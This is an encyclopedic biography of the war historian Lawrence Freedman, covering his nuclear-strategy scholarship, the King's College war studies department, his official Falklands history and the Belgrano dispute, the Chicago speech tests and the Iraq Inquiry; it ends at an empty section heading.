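# Lawrence Freedman: historian of war, official historian of the Falklands Campaign and member of the Iraq Inquiry

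## Education, nuclear strategy and the chair at King's College London

Sir Lawrence Freedman (born 1948) is a British historian of war and strategy and Emeritus Professor of War Studies at King's College London, where he held the chair from 1982 to 2014. War studies is an academic field that combines military history with politics, strategy, ethics and current policy. His history of nuclear strategy has been the standard survey for students of nuclear weapons since 1981. The British government chose him to write its official history of the Falklands Campaign, which gave him access to closed state papers, and later appointed him to its inquiry into the Iraq War. He also writes about ongoing wars, especially the war in Ukraine. In *Lawrence Freedman on Strategy*, an interview recorded in 2023, Jordan Schneider introduced him as "the dean of strategic studies".

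### From Whitley Bay to Oxford

Freedman attended Whitley Bay Grammar School, on the coast of north-east England, and then the universities of Manchester, York and Oxford, according to King's College London's profile, *Professor Sir Lawrence Freedman*. In an interview, Military History Matters' *Sir Lawrence Freedman* (2026), he traced his interest in his subject to an undergraduate course on nuclear weapons and arms control. He spent two years at York, first as a postgraduate and then as a teaching assistant, in a largely Marxist politics department. He left sure that he was no Marxist, but convinced that scholars should look for hidden structures of power and theorise a good deal.

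In October 1972 Freedman went to Oxford to write a doctorate, and the university assigned him Michael Howard (1922–2019) as his supervisor. Howard, who had no doctorate himself, had won the Military Cross in Italy, written a history of the Franco-Prussian War that helped make military history respectable, and set up the war studies department at King's. He then belonged to Oxford's politics faculty rather than its history faculty, which helps explain why he was assigned a student who had studied neither history nor international relations.

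In *Michael Howard* (2019), a reminiscence published after Howard's death, Freedman recalled explaining at the first supervision that he saw himself largely as a political sociologist. He wanted his thesis to examine the experts who advised American governments on nuclear weapons and to show that their advice had not been disinterested. He had already begun to rethink his approach, however. A couple of days earlier, he had bought Howard's essays, *Studies in War and Peace* (1970), and read them all in one night. They ranged from the Swiss strategist Jomini and the Battle of Waterloo through the world wars to nuclear strategy and disarmament. The essays challenged his easy assumptions about the nuclear age and showed him that a writer could explain events without losing sight of either wider social forces or the fallible people involved. He kept his project, but he no longer thought of it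 as an isolated case study in how governments make policy, and he realised that he would also have to understand the policies themselves.

Howard's supervision pushed Freedman further in the same direction. Howard accepted his sociological approach but kept reminding him that the subjects that interested him had a history and were easier to understand in chronological order and in context. Discussions of method bored Howard, who was satisfied with a decent literature review. He told Freedman to keep his sentences short and struck out his sarcasm, because he thought a well-argued case backed by evidence did more damage. When Freedman went to the United States for research in 1973, he carried letters of introduction from Howard to almost everyone who mattered.

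Freedman submitted the thesis in 1975. It examined what its title calls "the definition of the Soviet threat" in American decisions on strategic arms from 1961 to 1974. American governments chose which missiles and bombers to buy partly on the basis of what they believed the Soviet Union had or would soon have, and the evidence for those beliefs was incomplete. Freedman treated the beliefs as the work of particular officials in particular institutions, not simply as a reading of the facts. He has since said that people would now call this approach constructivism, the school of thought in international relations that studies how shared ideas shape what states take to be their interests and dangers.

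One of his chapters dealt with the Office of National Estimates, the part of the Central Intelligence Agency that drafted the government's agreed intelligence forecasts. In a draft, Freedman observed that its members were white, male and Ivy League, with no Jewish or black people among them, and argued that their similar backgrounds had led them to think alike. Howard thought the point quite irrelevant. Neither man persuaded the other, and Freedman remembers no other disagreement between them. The members' backgrounds alone are weak support for Freedman's argument, since analysts may also agree because they read the same evidence. But Freedman noticed that Howard's own background explained his indifference. Howard was comfortable with an administrative elite whose members shared a school, a regiment and a university, because he came from one.

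Freedman held a research fellowship at Nuffield College, Oxford, in 1974–75 and taught part-time at Balliol. He then moved to the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute that Howard had helped to found. In 1976 he went to the Royal Institute of International Affairs (Chatham House) to run a project on British foreign policy.

### The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy

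Freedman made his name with *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy*, which came out of his time at those two institutes. It was published in 1981, when relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were worsening and people were discussing nuclear war as a real possibility. He added chapters for the second and third editions, in 1989 and 2003. For the fourth, he and Jeffrey Michaels, a colleague at King's who had worked for NATO and the Pentagon, revised the entire original text. Archives that had opened since the earlier editions let them compare what strategists argued in public with what governments said in private.

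*The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy* (Freedman and Michaels, 2019) examines how states try to fit nuclear weapons into their security policies, given how horrific using them would be and that an enemy might reply in kind. This is a narrower problem than whether the weapons ought to exist. Following Basil Liddell Hart, the military writer who had been Howard's mentor, the book defines strategy as the art of distributing and applying military means to fulfil the ends of policy. Most military strategy concerns how to use forces against an armed opponent, but nuclear strategy has mostly concerned deterrence, which means discouraging an opponent from acting by threatening consequences worse than anything the action could gain.

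Deterrence is hard to study because when no attack comes, deterrence may not be the reason. A threat also deters only if the other side believes it, and a threat to start a war that would destroy both countries is hard to believe. Strategists therefore kept looking for ways of using nuclear weapons that a government might choose, such as smaller weapons, military targets and limited strikes, but nobody could promise that the war would stay limited. Freedman and Michaels warn that the word "evolution" in their title should not suggest steady progress, because the debates have gone round in cycles. If they see an underlying trend, it is "a steady resistance to the idea of an operational nuclear strategy", meaning any plan to fight with the weapons and come out ahead. In their view, whatever effective nuclear strategy there has been has depended on not using the weapons.

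Freedman and Michaels begin with a doctrine that predates the atomic bomb and that nuclear strategists inherited. After the First World War, airmen in several countries developed the theory of strategic bombardment, which later writers associated with the Italian Giulio Douhet. Industrial war had drawn in whole societies, and the side whose society collapsed first had lost. Bombers could fly over the armies and strike industry and its workforce directly, so the airmen expected them to cause that collapse quickly and spare everyone another four years of trench warfare. Freedman and Michaels object that much of this rested on intuition, and that part of it was propaganda by ambitious officers who wanted an independent service and a larger share of the budget. The promise of quick victory led the airmen to play down other uses of aircraft, such as support for armies, and to discount the possibility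 that defenders would find ways to resist. They were wrong to believe that bombers could avoid a contest with the enemy's forces. Their theory was an early version of the belief that a surprise attack can settle a war quickly with a decisive first blow, which Freedman has continued to criticise in later books.

Nuclear weapons revived that belief. Freedman told Schneider that for a commander like the American general Curtis LeMay, winning a nuclear war meant striking first with the maximum carnage and assuming that the enemy could not respond. He thinks the Americans might conceivably have got away with this in the early 1960s, though the consequences would have been appalling. By the middle of the decade they could not have. Strategists had by then learned to distinguish a first-strike capability, the power to disarm the enemy by attacking first, from a second-strike capability, the power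 to absorb such an attack and still retaliate. If both sides have a first-strike capability, each has reason to fire before the other does, but neither gains by hurrying if both can retaliate.

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, moved from a strategy that deliberately targeted civilians to a brief "no cities" doctrine, which meant aiming at the enemy's forces and sparing its population. He then adopted mutual assured destruction, under which each side remains able to destroy the other's society even if attacked first. This led to a surprising argument against missile defence. If one side protected its cities, the other would build more missiles to restore the threat, setting off an arms race.

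Freedman is sceptical of that last step. In the interview with Schneider he said that arms-race stability had not been the crucial consideration. Defences failed because attackers could overwhelm them with decoys and with several warheads on each missile. Washington and Moscow had each reached this conclusion independently, and the arms-control agreements of 1972 confirmed it. If he is right, arms control deserves less credit for restraint than its supporters have given it, and the technical balance between attack and defence deserves more. A change in that balance could then undo the restraint.

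Egeland, Fraise and Taha (2021) make the most searching criticism of the book in *Casting the atomic canon*, which compares all four editions. They do not dispute the book's standing, and quote another scholar who called it "the bible" of the subject. But they argue that Freedman and others in his field treat the classic texts of nuclear strategy as impartial contributions to a search for general truths, and separate the arguments from the economic and political circumstances that produced them, so that readers learn less about who stood to gain from them.

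The criticism is pointed because Freedman went to Oxford to show that the experts were not disinterested. It is partly fair, since Freedman and Michaels state that they are writing a history of ideas and not of decision-making, and that form does give more weight to arguments than to who paid for them. But their pages on the airmen do what the critics ask for. Egeland and colleagues themselves praise the account of how President Obama, to get an arms-reduction treaty through the Senate, agreed to rebuild nearly the whole American arsenal.

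Their second charge, that scholars take the effects of nuclear threats as self-evident, is harder to answer. Freedman and Michaels write in their introduction that fear of disaster seems to have made governments cautious, but grant that the record cannot prove it. Some pages later they credit nuclear strategy with "deterring major war", more or less as fact. The first claim is safer, because nobody can test how the Cold War would have gone without nuclear weapons.

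In 1989 Freedman judged that nuclear strategy was exhausted intellectually and politically, but recent rearmament has made that judgement look premature. By 2019 he and Michaels had removed the earlier statement that the two sides "successfully managed" the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and had conceded that the world survived several close calls as much by luck as by management.

### War studies at King's

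Freedman became Professor of War Studies on 1 April 1982, the day before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands. He took over a small department that owed most of its large reputation to Howard. Morgan-Owen and Finch (2022), in *The Unrepentant Historian*, think the usual story that Howard created it single-handed is overstated. King's had opened a department of military science in 1848 and another of military studies in the 1920s, which it renamed War Studies in 1943 and closed in 1948. Howard, who became lecturer in military studies in 1953, revived the subject with the help of senior London professors. One of them, the diplomatic historian Charles Webster, is supposed to have settled the name by banging on the table and asking what was wrong with "War Studies" if the subject was war. War Studies became fully independent of the history department in 1961, and King's dates the present department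 from 1962.

Howard called war studies a collection of different disciplines, each with uses elsewhere, and never claimed to have invented a new one. He wanted historians, economists, lawyers and social scientists to work on one subject. His successors have not defined the field much further. Maiolo, a member of the department, writes in *The Development of War Studies at King's College London* that its only disputes have come when it tried to define itself. The loose definition suited Freedman, who came to the field as a sociologist, had trained under a historian and wrote about current policy. But Morgan-Owen and Finch point out that with so loose a definition, a great deal of good work on war can add up to less than the sum of its parts.

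When Howard left for Oxford in 1968, the department consisted of three academics and a secretary. He later credited Freedman with turning it into a "vast empire" on both banks of the Thames. This growth seems to have come late. According to Maiolo, the department never had more than twelve staff, including part-timers, in the 1980s and 1990s, and taught about 30 master's students a year and some 50 doctoral students. Philpott (2011), in *Le Department of War Studies du King's College de Londres*, writes that the single master's course had about 80 students a year before the department expanded after the attacks of 11 September 2001. By 2011 there were 13 master's courses with more than 400 students. The department now teaches over 1,500 students and has about 200 researchers, according to King's College London's *War Studies at 60*.

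Freedman had given up the headship in 1997, so most of this growth happened under other heads, and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq created much of the demand. He can claim the groundwork, including the department's first undergraduate degree, which began while he ran it. King's College London's *WAR STUDIES*, the catalogue of the departmental archive, dates the degree to 1992, though the university celebrated the programme's thirtieth anniversary only in 2024. King's also moved into educating serving officers. Philpott dates the new Department of Defence Studies, which teaches at the armed forces' staff college, to 1997; Maiolo connects it with a government contract of 2000. Freedman was the first head of the university's School of Social Science and Public Policy, from 2000, and vice-principal of King's from 2003 to 2013. He retired in 2014 as emeritus professor.

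The government contract raises a long-standing question about whether war studies at King's, and Freedman himself, are too close to the state. The department is half a mile from Whitehall, and its members advise ministers and train officials. Scholars elsewhere sometimes think it too close, but Maiolo calls this perception mistaken and cites the many colleagues who opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Their opposition shows that staff are free to disagree with a government, but access may still affect what scholars choose to study or how they judge the people who granted it. Assessing that requires looking at particular pieces of work.

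The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, elected Freedman a Fellow in 1995. He became a Commander of the Order of the British Empire (CBE), a rank just below a knighthood, in 1996. He was knighted in 2003 as a Knight Commander of the Order of St Michael and St George (KCMG), an order that mostly rewards service in foreign affairs. In 2006 the Royal United Services Institute, a defence research institute in London, gave him its Chesney Gold Medal for a lifetime's contribution to defence and international security. He joined the Privy Council, the Crown's formal body of advisers, in 2009 when he was appointed to the Iraq Inquiry.

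## The official history of the Falklands Campaign

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British colony of about 1,800 people in the South Atlantic, on 2 April 1982. Margaret Thatcher's government sent a naval task force to retake them, while American, Peruvian and United Nations mediators tried to arrange a settlement. British troops landed in May, and the Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June. Bernard Porter, reviewing Freedman's history in the *London Review of Books* in 2005, put the dead at 253 British and 655 Argentine.

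Freedman had been a professor for one day when the war began. In *Writing Official History*, a lecture he gave in October 2009, he recalled thinking at first that he knew enough about military matters to comment sensibly, but soon finding that he did not. His expertise was in nuclear strategy, which had no bearing on this war, and he knew little about warship design or army tactics. He decided that a professor of war studies ought to understand the wars people were actually fighting.

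Freedman followed the campaign closely and wrote two books about it. *Britain and the Falklands War* (1988) was a brief overview. He wrote *Signals of War* (1990) with the Argentine analyst Virginia Gamba-Stonehouse, using material from both countries to show how each side's calculations led to war and why diplomacy failed to stop it escalating. He planned to return to the subject in 2013, on the eve of his retirement, when the 30-year rule would have opened the British archives. But in 1996 the government asked him to write the official history. He agreed terms with the Cabinet Office under the Conservatives, and the new Labour prime minister, Tony Blair, announced the appointment in July 1997.

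Both volumes came out on 28 June 2005, according to MercoPress' *Book Review* (2005), which appeared the next day. Some sources, including the Northern Ireland Office, give a later date, which is that of the revised 2007 paperback. The first volume (253 pages) covers the origins of the dispute up to the eve of the invasion. The second (849 pages) runs from the war to the restoration of diplomatic relations in 1990.

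### How an official history is made

The British government has commissioned official histories since 1908, at first on military and naval subjects. In 1941 it added a series on the home front in the Second World War, and in 1966 Harold Wilson's government extended the programme to peacetime subjects. Lowe, himself an official historian, describes the procedure in *Writing an early third draft of history?* A committee of officials draws up a list of subjects, and a cross-party group of Privy Counsellors amends and approves it. Their approval also authorises the historian to read the papers of all previous governments, according to the Cabinet Office's *The Review of the Government's Official History Programme* (2009), by the retired civil servant Sir Joseph Pilling. The prime minister then appoints the historian, who signs a contract, undergoes security clearance and must obey the Official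 Secrets Acts. Every department with an interest in the subject vets the finished manuscript.

Freedman accepts that official history can look like "a sort of devilish bargain", in which a historian gets privileged access in return for a sanitised account. He read diplomatic telegrams, official submissions, boxes of military signals and raw intelligence reports. In return he had to keep quiet about much of what he learned and avoid picking on individual officials. The rest was negotiable. When an agency objected to a disclosure, he could point out that the information was already public, or find subtler wording it would accept. He faced many difficult decisions over material that was extremely interesting but not really essential. But he would not leave out anything that had materially affected the campaign, including intelligence, or avoid an issue that knowledgeable readers would expect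 him to cover.

He also had a practical reason to be candid. Thatcher, her defence secretary and many of the commanders and diplomats had already published their own accounts, so readers would have noticed a whitewash.

The Independent's *'Belgrano' ordered to attack British ships on day before sinking*, from December 2003, reported that arguments over what Freedman could include had repeatedly delayed the book. An intercepted Argentine signal caused particular trouble because officials at GCHQ, the agency that intercepts foreign communications, feared that printing it would set a precedent, though they eventually allowed it.

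Richard Aldrich, a historian of intelligence, admired the book but was uneasy about what it left out. Aldrich (2006) took the title *'Even had I wanted to…'* from the preface, where Freedman concedes that a full public evaluation of the intelligence agencies would have been impossible. Aldrich noticed that the only significant discussion of intercepts concerns the cruiser *General Belgrano*, where they help to clear the government of wrongdoing. Elsewhere Freedman avoids the subject, even where the facts were no longer secret. For example, he does not mention that HMS *Endurance* was a listening station, although its captain had written so in 1997. These omissions do not make the *Belgrano* intercept false, but they do mean that the government released this kind of evidence where it helped the official case, and that readers have only Freedman's word that nothing important is missing.

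On other matters he used his access to criticise the government. In March 1982 Argentine scrap-metal workers landed without permission on South Georgia, then a dependency of the Falklands. Freedman concluded that the British government's forceful response, which ministers had not thought through, triggered the Argentine junta's decision to invade. He also devoted a chapter to the Franks inquiry, which in 1983 cleared the government of failing to foresee the invasion. He found that Lord Franks's committee had relied on a review of the intelligence by a senior member of the intelligence community, and that even the Cabinet Office had thought this odd at the time. Aldrich thought Freedman largely agreed with the inquiry's findings but doubted its process, whereas the historian Ged Martin, in the review *Lawrence Freedman*, thought he had rejected its main verdict.

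### Diplomacy, battles and blame

Some critics complained that Freedman had covered the diplomacy in minute detail and the fighting too briefly. Freedman admitted that this partly reflected his own preference, as he is more at home with policy than with military operations. It also reflected the archives. Whitehall and Parliament had spent most of their time on diplomacy, and the prime minister's files contained many reports from embassies but very little about how to use the armed forces. The land battles were also short, and most of the major ones took place in the last few days of the war.

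Since the late 1960s British and Argentine negotiators had disagreed over whether the islanders' "wishes" should be paramount or whether the two governments need only take account of their "interests". The first wording gave the islanders a veto, and the second let the governments overrule them.

Privileged access helped Freedman much less with the land fighting, and he could not settle many of the veterans' disagreements about it. The army lacked secure communications, so officers mostly passed reports up and down by word of mouth, and some units threw away their records of signals almost immediately. During the battle of Mount Tumbledown someone sent a long situation report by radio, but nobody kept a copy. Freedman often had to rely on earlier writers who had interviewed the participants while their memories were fresh.

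Freedman did not name individuals who might be to blame for particular disasters, such as the loss of the destroyer *Sheffield*, or of the landing ship *Sir Galahad*, which Argentine aircraft hit while Welsh Guards were still on board. He was reluctant to censure people for what they did under pressures he had never experienced, and thought it unfair to criticise them in an official history when they had no right of reply. However, Martin points out that Freedman twice reports doubts about whether one named senior officer was fit to command, and thinks these references are invidious.

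Freedman is more certain that Britain could have lost the campaign. The result might have been different if the Argentines had kept their navy at sea, or attacked the ships carrying troops and equipment instead of their escorts. Losing one of the two British aircraft carriers would have forced the government to reconsider the campaign. The carriers' vulnerability is central to his account of the war's most controversial episode, the sinking of the General Belgrano.

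### The sinking of the *General Belgrano*

On 2 May 1982 the submarine HMS *Conqueror* torpedoed the *Belgrano* and killed 323 people, the largest single loss of life in the war. The cruiser was outside the 200-mile exclusion zone that Britain had declared around the islands, and was sailing away from the British fleet. That weekend President Fernando Belaúnde Terry of Peru was promoting a peace plan with American support. Opponents of the war, most persistently the Labour MP Tam Dalyell, accused Thatcher of having the ship sunk to wreck the plan.

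The government made the accusation easier to believe. John Nott, the defence secretary, told the House of Commons two days later that the cruiser had been closing on the task force. Freedman judges that the government's first account was wrong on several important points, and that ministers failed to correct it when they had better information. Norton-Taylor reported in the *Guardian* that ministers and officials were still debating in March 1984 whether to reveal when the British had first sighted the ship. Freedman found very little in the files about the sinking itself and a great deal about how to answer questions on it.

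Aldrich sets out Freedman's reconstruction of events. On 1 May the Argentine navy ordered its ships to find the British task force and launch a "massive attack", and it sent the *Belgrano* south as part of the operation. British intelligence intercepted the order. The War Cabinet, the small group of ministers directing the campaign, then met at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, and approved a military request to attack the cruiser outside the zone. The Argentines had meanwhile told their ships to turn back. The British intercepted that message too, but did not distribute it until the next day.

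Freedman therefore does not claim that the *Belgrano* was about to attack when *Conqueror* fired. He said on publication day that commanders had at first feared a pincer movement by Argentine ships (BBC News, *Falklands ships had nuclear arms*, 2005). That movement was over by the time of the sinking, but they still worried about the Argentine navy in general and wanted to deter it. According to the NZ Herald's report on the book, they would have preferred to sink an aircraft carrier but could not find one.

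Campaigners who have investigated the sinking of the *Belgrano* since the 1980s criticise Freedman's account in the Belgrano Inquiry's article *A Fabricated 'Official History' by Freedman*. They argue that London knew about the Peruvian plan before the attack, whereas Freedman accepts the government's statement that the news arrived about three hours after it. They quote Cecil Parkinson, a member of the War Cabinet, who said on television in 1984 that ministers "knew all the time that there were continuing processes". They also doubt that the intercept is genuine. They ask why GCHQ kept it secret for two decades when it would have spared Thatcher years of awkward questions, and why it was missing from the secret dossier on the sinking that the civil servant Clive Ponting compiled for the defence secretary, Michael Heseltine.

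They prefer a report that the journalist David Leigh published in the *Observer* in 1985. According to Leigh, the *Belgrano* had orders only to patrol to a set point and return, and the attack order of 1 May went to two other groups of ships. GCHQ had a message confirming those groups' recall soon after 5.19 a.m. on 2 May, hours before the War Cabinet's decision.

Leigh's timing need not conflict with Freedman's, because GCHQ could have held the message without passing it to ministers. But the two men contradict each other on whether the *Belgrano* had orders to attack, and the ship's captain, Héctor Bonzo, has made statements that support each side. In 1983 he called the idea that he had threatened the task force "absolute nonsense". Twenty years later, The Independent reported, he said that his mission had been to attack and that his withdrawal was only temporary.

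The charge that Thatcher wanted to stop a peace deal is weaker than the doubts about the intercept. Parkinson's remark was vague, and a minister could know that other governments were looking for a settlement without knowing that one was close. The Belgrano Inquiry also records that Britain had changed its rules of engagement on 30 April to allow an attack on the Argentine carrier, before the weekend of the Peruvian initiative. If the navy was already hunting for a carrier, military reasons are enough to explain why it wanted to sink a cruiser.

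Cornish (2006), in *On the front line of truth about war*, found Freedman's rejection of the peace-plan theory persuasive, but thought a final verdict on the history would have to wait until the public could see the documents. Later disclosures have not settled the matter. In 2012 Parkinson said the War Cabinet had acted on intercepts from Chile, according to The Independent's *Sinking the Belgrano*. PoliticsHome has reported that in 2023 the National Archives withdrew a prime ministerial file on the sinking that had been open since 2016.

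### Woodward, Clapp and Thompson

The history also reopened an old quarrel among the British commanders. Rear Admiral Sandy Woodward led the carrier group, Commodore Michael Clapp the amphibious ships, and Brigadier Julian Thompson the troops who were to land. At first Woodward was in charge of all three groups. Clapp wanted to deal directly with Admiral Sir John Fieldhouse, who commanded the whole task force from Northwood, near London. Fieldhouse agreed, and by 10 April all the group commanders reported to him.

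Woodward then became first among equals. Freedman thinks Fieldhouse's staff mainly wanted Woodward to co-ordinate shared ships, such as escorts, and to put the defence of the carriers first. But it was unclear how much say this gave him in other people's decisions. Clapp and Thompson had to choose the landing place, for instance, but their choice affected how long Woodward could keep aircraft over it.

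The commanders still described the command arrangement differently 20 years later, at a seminar where Freedman gave the opening paper. In the transcript, which Dorman, Kandiah and Staerck (2005) edited as *The Falklands War*, Woodward calls himself the senior task group commander. Major General Jeremy Moore, who took over the land forces from Thompson, says that he and Woodward were "co-equal". He says Woodward would have been first among equals only if the question had arisen, and that it did not arise.

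Freedman believes that poor communications did far more harm than the ambiguous chain of command. The secure telephone system could connect only two people at a time and often left meanings unclear. Woodward and Clapp could each discuss the same problem with Fieldhouse without knowing that the other had done so. Freedman blames such hurried conversations for misunderstandings about the Rapier anti-aircraft missile and about a proposed feint to draw out the Argentine forces. Many of the commanders had not known one another before the war, and they had few chances to meet once it began.

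Woodward's later view gives Freedman some support. According to the Wavell Room, he admitted in the second edition of his memoirs that he had lacked experience of amphibious warfare and had not communicated adequately with his nominal equals. A review in The Naval Review of a later biography of Clapp attributes part of the trouble to the command structure. Poor communication and the command structure are hard to separate as causes, since officers who are unsure who is in charge have more to explain to each other.

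Thompson also disagreed with London about when to advance. After the Argentines sank the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a converted container ship carrying much-needed helicopters, he was inclined to wait for a second brigade. The British had already lost several ships, and ministers feared that international pressure for a ceasefire would leave them with only a toehold. This disagreement led to the battle of Goose Green.

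After the first edition appeared, Freedman joined Woodward, Clapp and Thompson in discussions that helped them agree on many of the causes of their disputes. For the second edition, he corrected many small details and revised larger points about command and the role of the Royal Navy.

### Reception

Most reviewers praised the book. Cornish called it meticulous and thought Freedman had balanced independence with access. But several reviewers first had to address the word "official". Pilling found that the word put off members of the public, who thought it meant the government decided what the books said. He recommended the name "Public History Programme". The government never published a response to his review, but Hansard records a minister telling the Commons in 2026 that it would consider resuming the programme.

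Porter remarked in the London Review of Books that the "Sir" before Freedman's name on the jacket would make some readers more suspicious. The Belgrano Inquiry states that Blair knighted Freedman and then asked him to write the history. But Freedman accepted the commission in 1997 and was not knighted until 2003. The notice of his appointment in Times Higher Education gives his name without "Sir".

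Lowe warned that historians who spend years in one institution's records can absorb its assumptions without noticing, a subtler danger than political pressure. Freedman acknowledged that he was writing about British policy from British archives. Porter found the history "highly empathetic" and kind to nearly everyone on the British side, but trusted Freedman's assurance that nobody had restricted what he saw. Porter also noted that Freedman doubts that Colonel "H" Jones's charge at Goose Green broke the enemy's will to resist, as the citation for the campaign's most famous Victoria Cross claimed.

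The most damaging criticism concerns the opening chapter, on the centuries before the modern dispute. In the *Falkland Islands Newsletter* (2009), Graham Pascoe and Peter Pepper called the book the best study of the war but listed many errors in that chapter. Freedman had written that Captain Onslow, who reasserted British control in 1833, told the Argentine commander that the islands belonged to no one, but Onslow's report shows that he claimed them for the Crown. Freedman also mentioned a penal colony that never existed and a governor whom Buenos Aires never appointed. He misnamed David Jewett, an American officer in Argentine service, as Daniel, and repeated a story that Jewett ordered 50 ships to leave the islands in 1820. The figure was someone else's guess, made 12 years later.

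Pascoe and Pepper, who support the British claim, objected that the mistakes made the Argentine case look stronger than it was. Freedman accepted their corrections. He explained in the same issue of the Falkland Islands Newsletter that this was the only chapter for which he had done no original research, and that he had meant to set out each side's arguments, not write a new history of the period. He doubted that anyone could finish the chapter thinking the Argentine case strong, but said he would have wanted the errors corrected whichever side they helped. Pascoe and Pepper cite pages in both editions, so the mistakes had survived his 2007 revision.

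## The Chicago speech and the Iraq Inquiry

In March 1999, while Freedman was still working on the Falklands history, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to make its leader, Slobodan Milosevic, end the oppression of ethnic Albanians in the province of Kosovo. By mid-April the bombing was not obviously succeeding, and Tony Blair and President Clinton disagreed about whether to threaten a ground invasion. NATO's leaders were about to meet in Washington. On 12 April Jonathan Powell, Blair's chief of staff, asked Freedman to draft some ideas for a speech by the end of the week.

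Freedman knew Powell from Powell's time at the Foreign Office, but he had met Blair only a couple of times, before the 1997 election. In *Force and the international community* (2017), an article about the episode, he recalled that he did not know who else Powell had asked and did not expect the prime minister to use anything he wrote. He sent five pages on 16 April. Six days later Blair spoke to the Economic Club of Chicago, and the passage on intervention followed the memo closely. The draft had bypassed the usual review by other departments, and Freedman heard afterwards that the Foreign Office was deeply unimpressed. In *From Kosovo to the May doctrine* (2017), an essay for the New Statesman, he called it a curiosity of his career that his best-known piece of writing took him a day and appeared under somebody else's name.

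### The Chicago tests

In the memo, *Chicago Speech*, Freedman started from the principle that states should not interfere in each other's affairs, and wrote that no state should feel entitled to change another's political system. He allowed exceptions for genocide, for oppression that drives masses of refugees into neighbouring countries, and for regimes based on minority rule, such as apartheid South Africa. But there were far too many brutal regimes for the West to right every wrong, so governments needed a way to choose. He suggested five tests:

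1. "Are we sure of our case?" The origins of many conflicts are confused, and media reports of atrocities may lack context.
2. "Have we exhausted all diplomatic options?" Governments must sometimes negotiate, and negotiate seriously, with evil-doers.
3. "Are there military operations that we can sensibly and prudently undertake?" NATO was finding even one small European country difficult.
4. "Are we prepared for the long term?" An intervening power cannot walk away when the fighting stops.
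5. "Do we have national interests involved?" The case for action is stronger if so.

Freedman took the idea of a checklist from American officials. Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defence secretary, set out six tests for using military force in 1984, a year after a suicide bomber killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut. He wanted the United States to fight only for vital interests, with clear objectives and public support, and as a last resort. Colin Powell, then the country's most senior military officer, published a similar list of questions in 1992. Many of these requirements go back to the Christian doctrine of the just war, which allowed war only to right a serious wrong, with a reasonable prospect of success, and after peaceful means had failed.

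Weinberger and Colin Powell mainly wanted to keep American troops out of other countries' conflicts, or to get them home quickly. Freedman thought the war in Bosnia had shown the limits of this approach. Outside powers had intervened there half-heartedly, and their troops could end up watching massacres they were unable to stop, as at Srebrenica in 1995. His fourth test was a direct rebuke to American talk of "exit strategies", which he thought irresponsible and useful to the enemy.

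The first test also drew on events in 1996, when Western governments nearly sent troops to help Rwandan refugees in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, without being sure what was happening there. Freedman had also been reading about Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state during the Cuban missile crisis, who preferred a blockade to an air strike partly because it was easier to defend as lawful. This is why Freedman included no separate legal test, though he admits that he conveyed the idea badly. He hesitated over the fifth test, but kept it because he doubted that many interventions would be purely humanitarian. He thought it could override the other four, as a reason either to stay out or to intervene.

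Blair kept all five questions but called them "considerations", a less demanding word, and cut most of the reasoning. Freedman had written that war is sometimes the only way to deal with "political forces" that inflict suffering. Blair said "dictators" instead, according to the text in the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, 9/11 to early January 2002*, which moved the first test away from humanitarian need and towards the character of a regime. He also dropped the advice about negotiating with evil-doers and a sentence saying there would always be political and economic reconstruction to do. Western Independent's blog post *Libya and the Iraq Inquiry* (2011) compares the two texts and highlights a line that Blair added elsewhere: "In the end values and interests merge." If they do, every war for good values is in the national interest, and the fifth test cannot rule any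 of them out. Freedman concedes that this part of the speech might make the test meaningless, but doubts that Blair intended it to.

Freedman says he wrote the tests to control the impulse to intervene, when the West seemed dominant and would keep facing calls to act. The memo supports this. But he also blamed many of the decade's problems on "two dangerous and ruthless men", Milosevic and Saddam Hussein, and Blair repeated the phrase. Freedman attributes this to timing. Britain and America had bombed Iraq for three days in December 1998, and Blair had presented the strikes as putting Saddam back in his cage, an alternative to overthrowing him. Still, a politician can use a list of conditions for war to justify going to war. Blair wrote "We do intervene – as per the Chicago speech" when he asked Jonathan Powell for a strategy on Iraq in March 2002.

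### The Inquiry and its findings

Britain joined the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003. On 15 June 2009, with the last British combat troops about to come home, Blair's successor Gordon Brown announced an inquiry into the period from summer 2001 to July 2009. Sir John Chilcot, a retired senior civil servant, chaired it. The other members were Freedman, Baroness Usha Prashar, the former ambassador to Moscow Sir Roderic Lyne, and the historian Sir Martin Gilbert, who fell ill in 2012 and died in 2015. Rangwala (2016), in *The Chilcot report*, pointed out that judges had chaired many earlier inquiries, whereas none of these five members had trained principally in law. An international lawyer, Dame Rosalyn Higgins, advised them.

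The Iraq Inquiry (2016) heard more than 150 witnesses, 35 of them in private, and received over 150,000 government documents. It persuaded the government to release extracts from Cabinet minutes and 29 of Blair's notes to President George W. Bush. The committee had no statutory powers, but it criticised individuals. It first showed them the draft criticisms and the supporting evidence so that they could reply, a procedure known as Maxwellisation.

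The Iraq Inquiry published its report of about 2.6 million words on 6 July 2016. It concluded that the diplomatic options had not been exhausted in March 2003 and that military action "was therefore not a last resort". Chilcot (2016), in *Statement by Sir John Chilcot*, said the Inquiry had also found that Blair's government presented the threat from Iraq's weapons of mass destruction with a certainty that the intelligence did not justify. The government had underestimated the consequences of invading, despite explicit warnings, its planning for the aftermath was "wholly inadequate", and it had failed to achieve its stated objectives. By July 2009 the invasion and the instability that followed had killed at least 150,000 Iraqis, most of them civilians, and more than 200 British citizens had died.

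The committee did not say whether the war was legal, which it said only a properly constituted and internationally recognised court could decide. But it called the circumstances in which the government had reached its legal position "far from satisfactory". In January 2003 the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, told Blair that force would require a further United Nations resolution. By 7 March he thought there was a "reasonable case" without one, and soon afterwards that this was the "better view", provided that Iraq had committed further breaches of its obligations. Blair confirmed that it had, but the committee could not establish on what basis.

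Blair replied the same day that he had not misled the country and had made the decision in good faith on the information he had. In the Tony Blair Institute's *Transcript* (2016), he adds that he still believes it was better to have made that decision.

### Freedman's place on the panel

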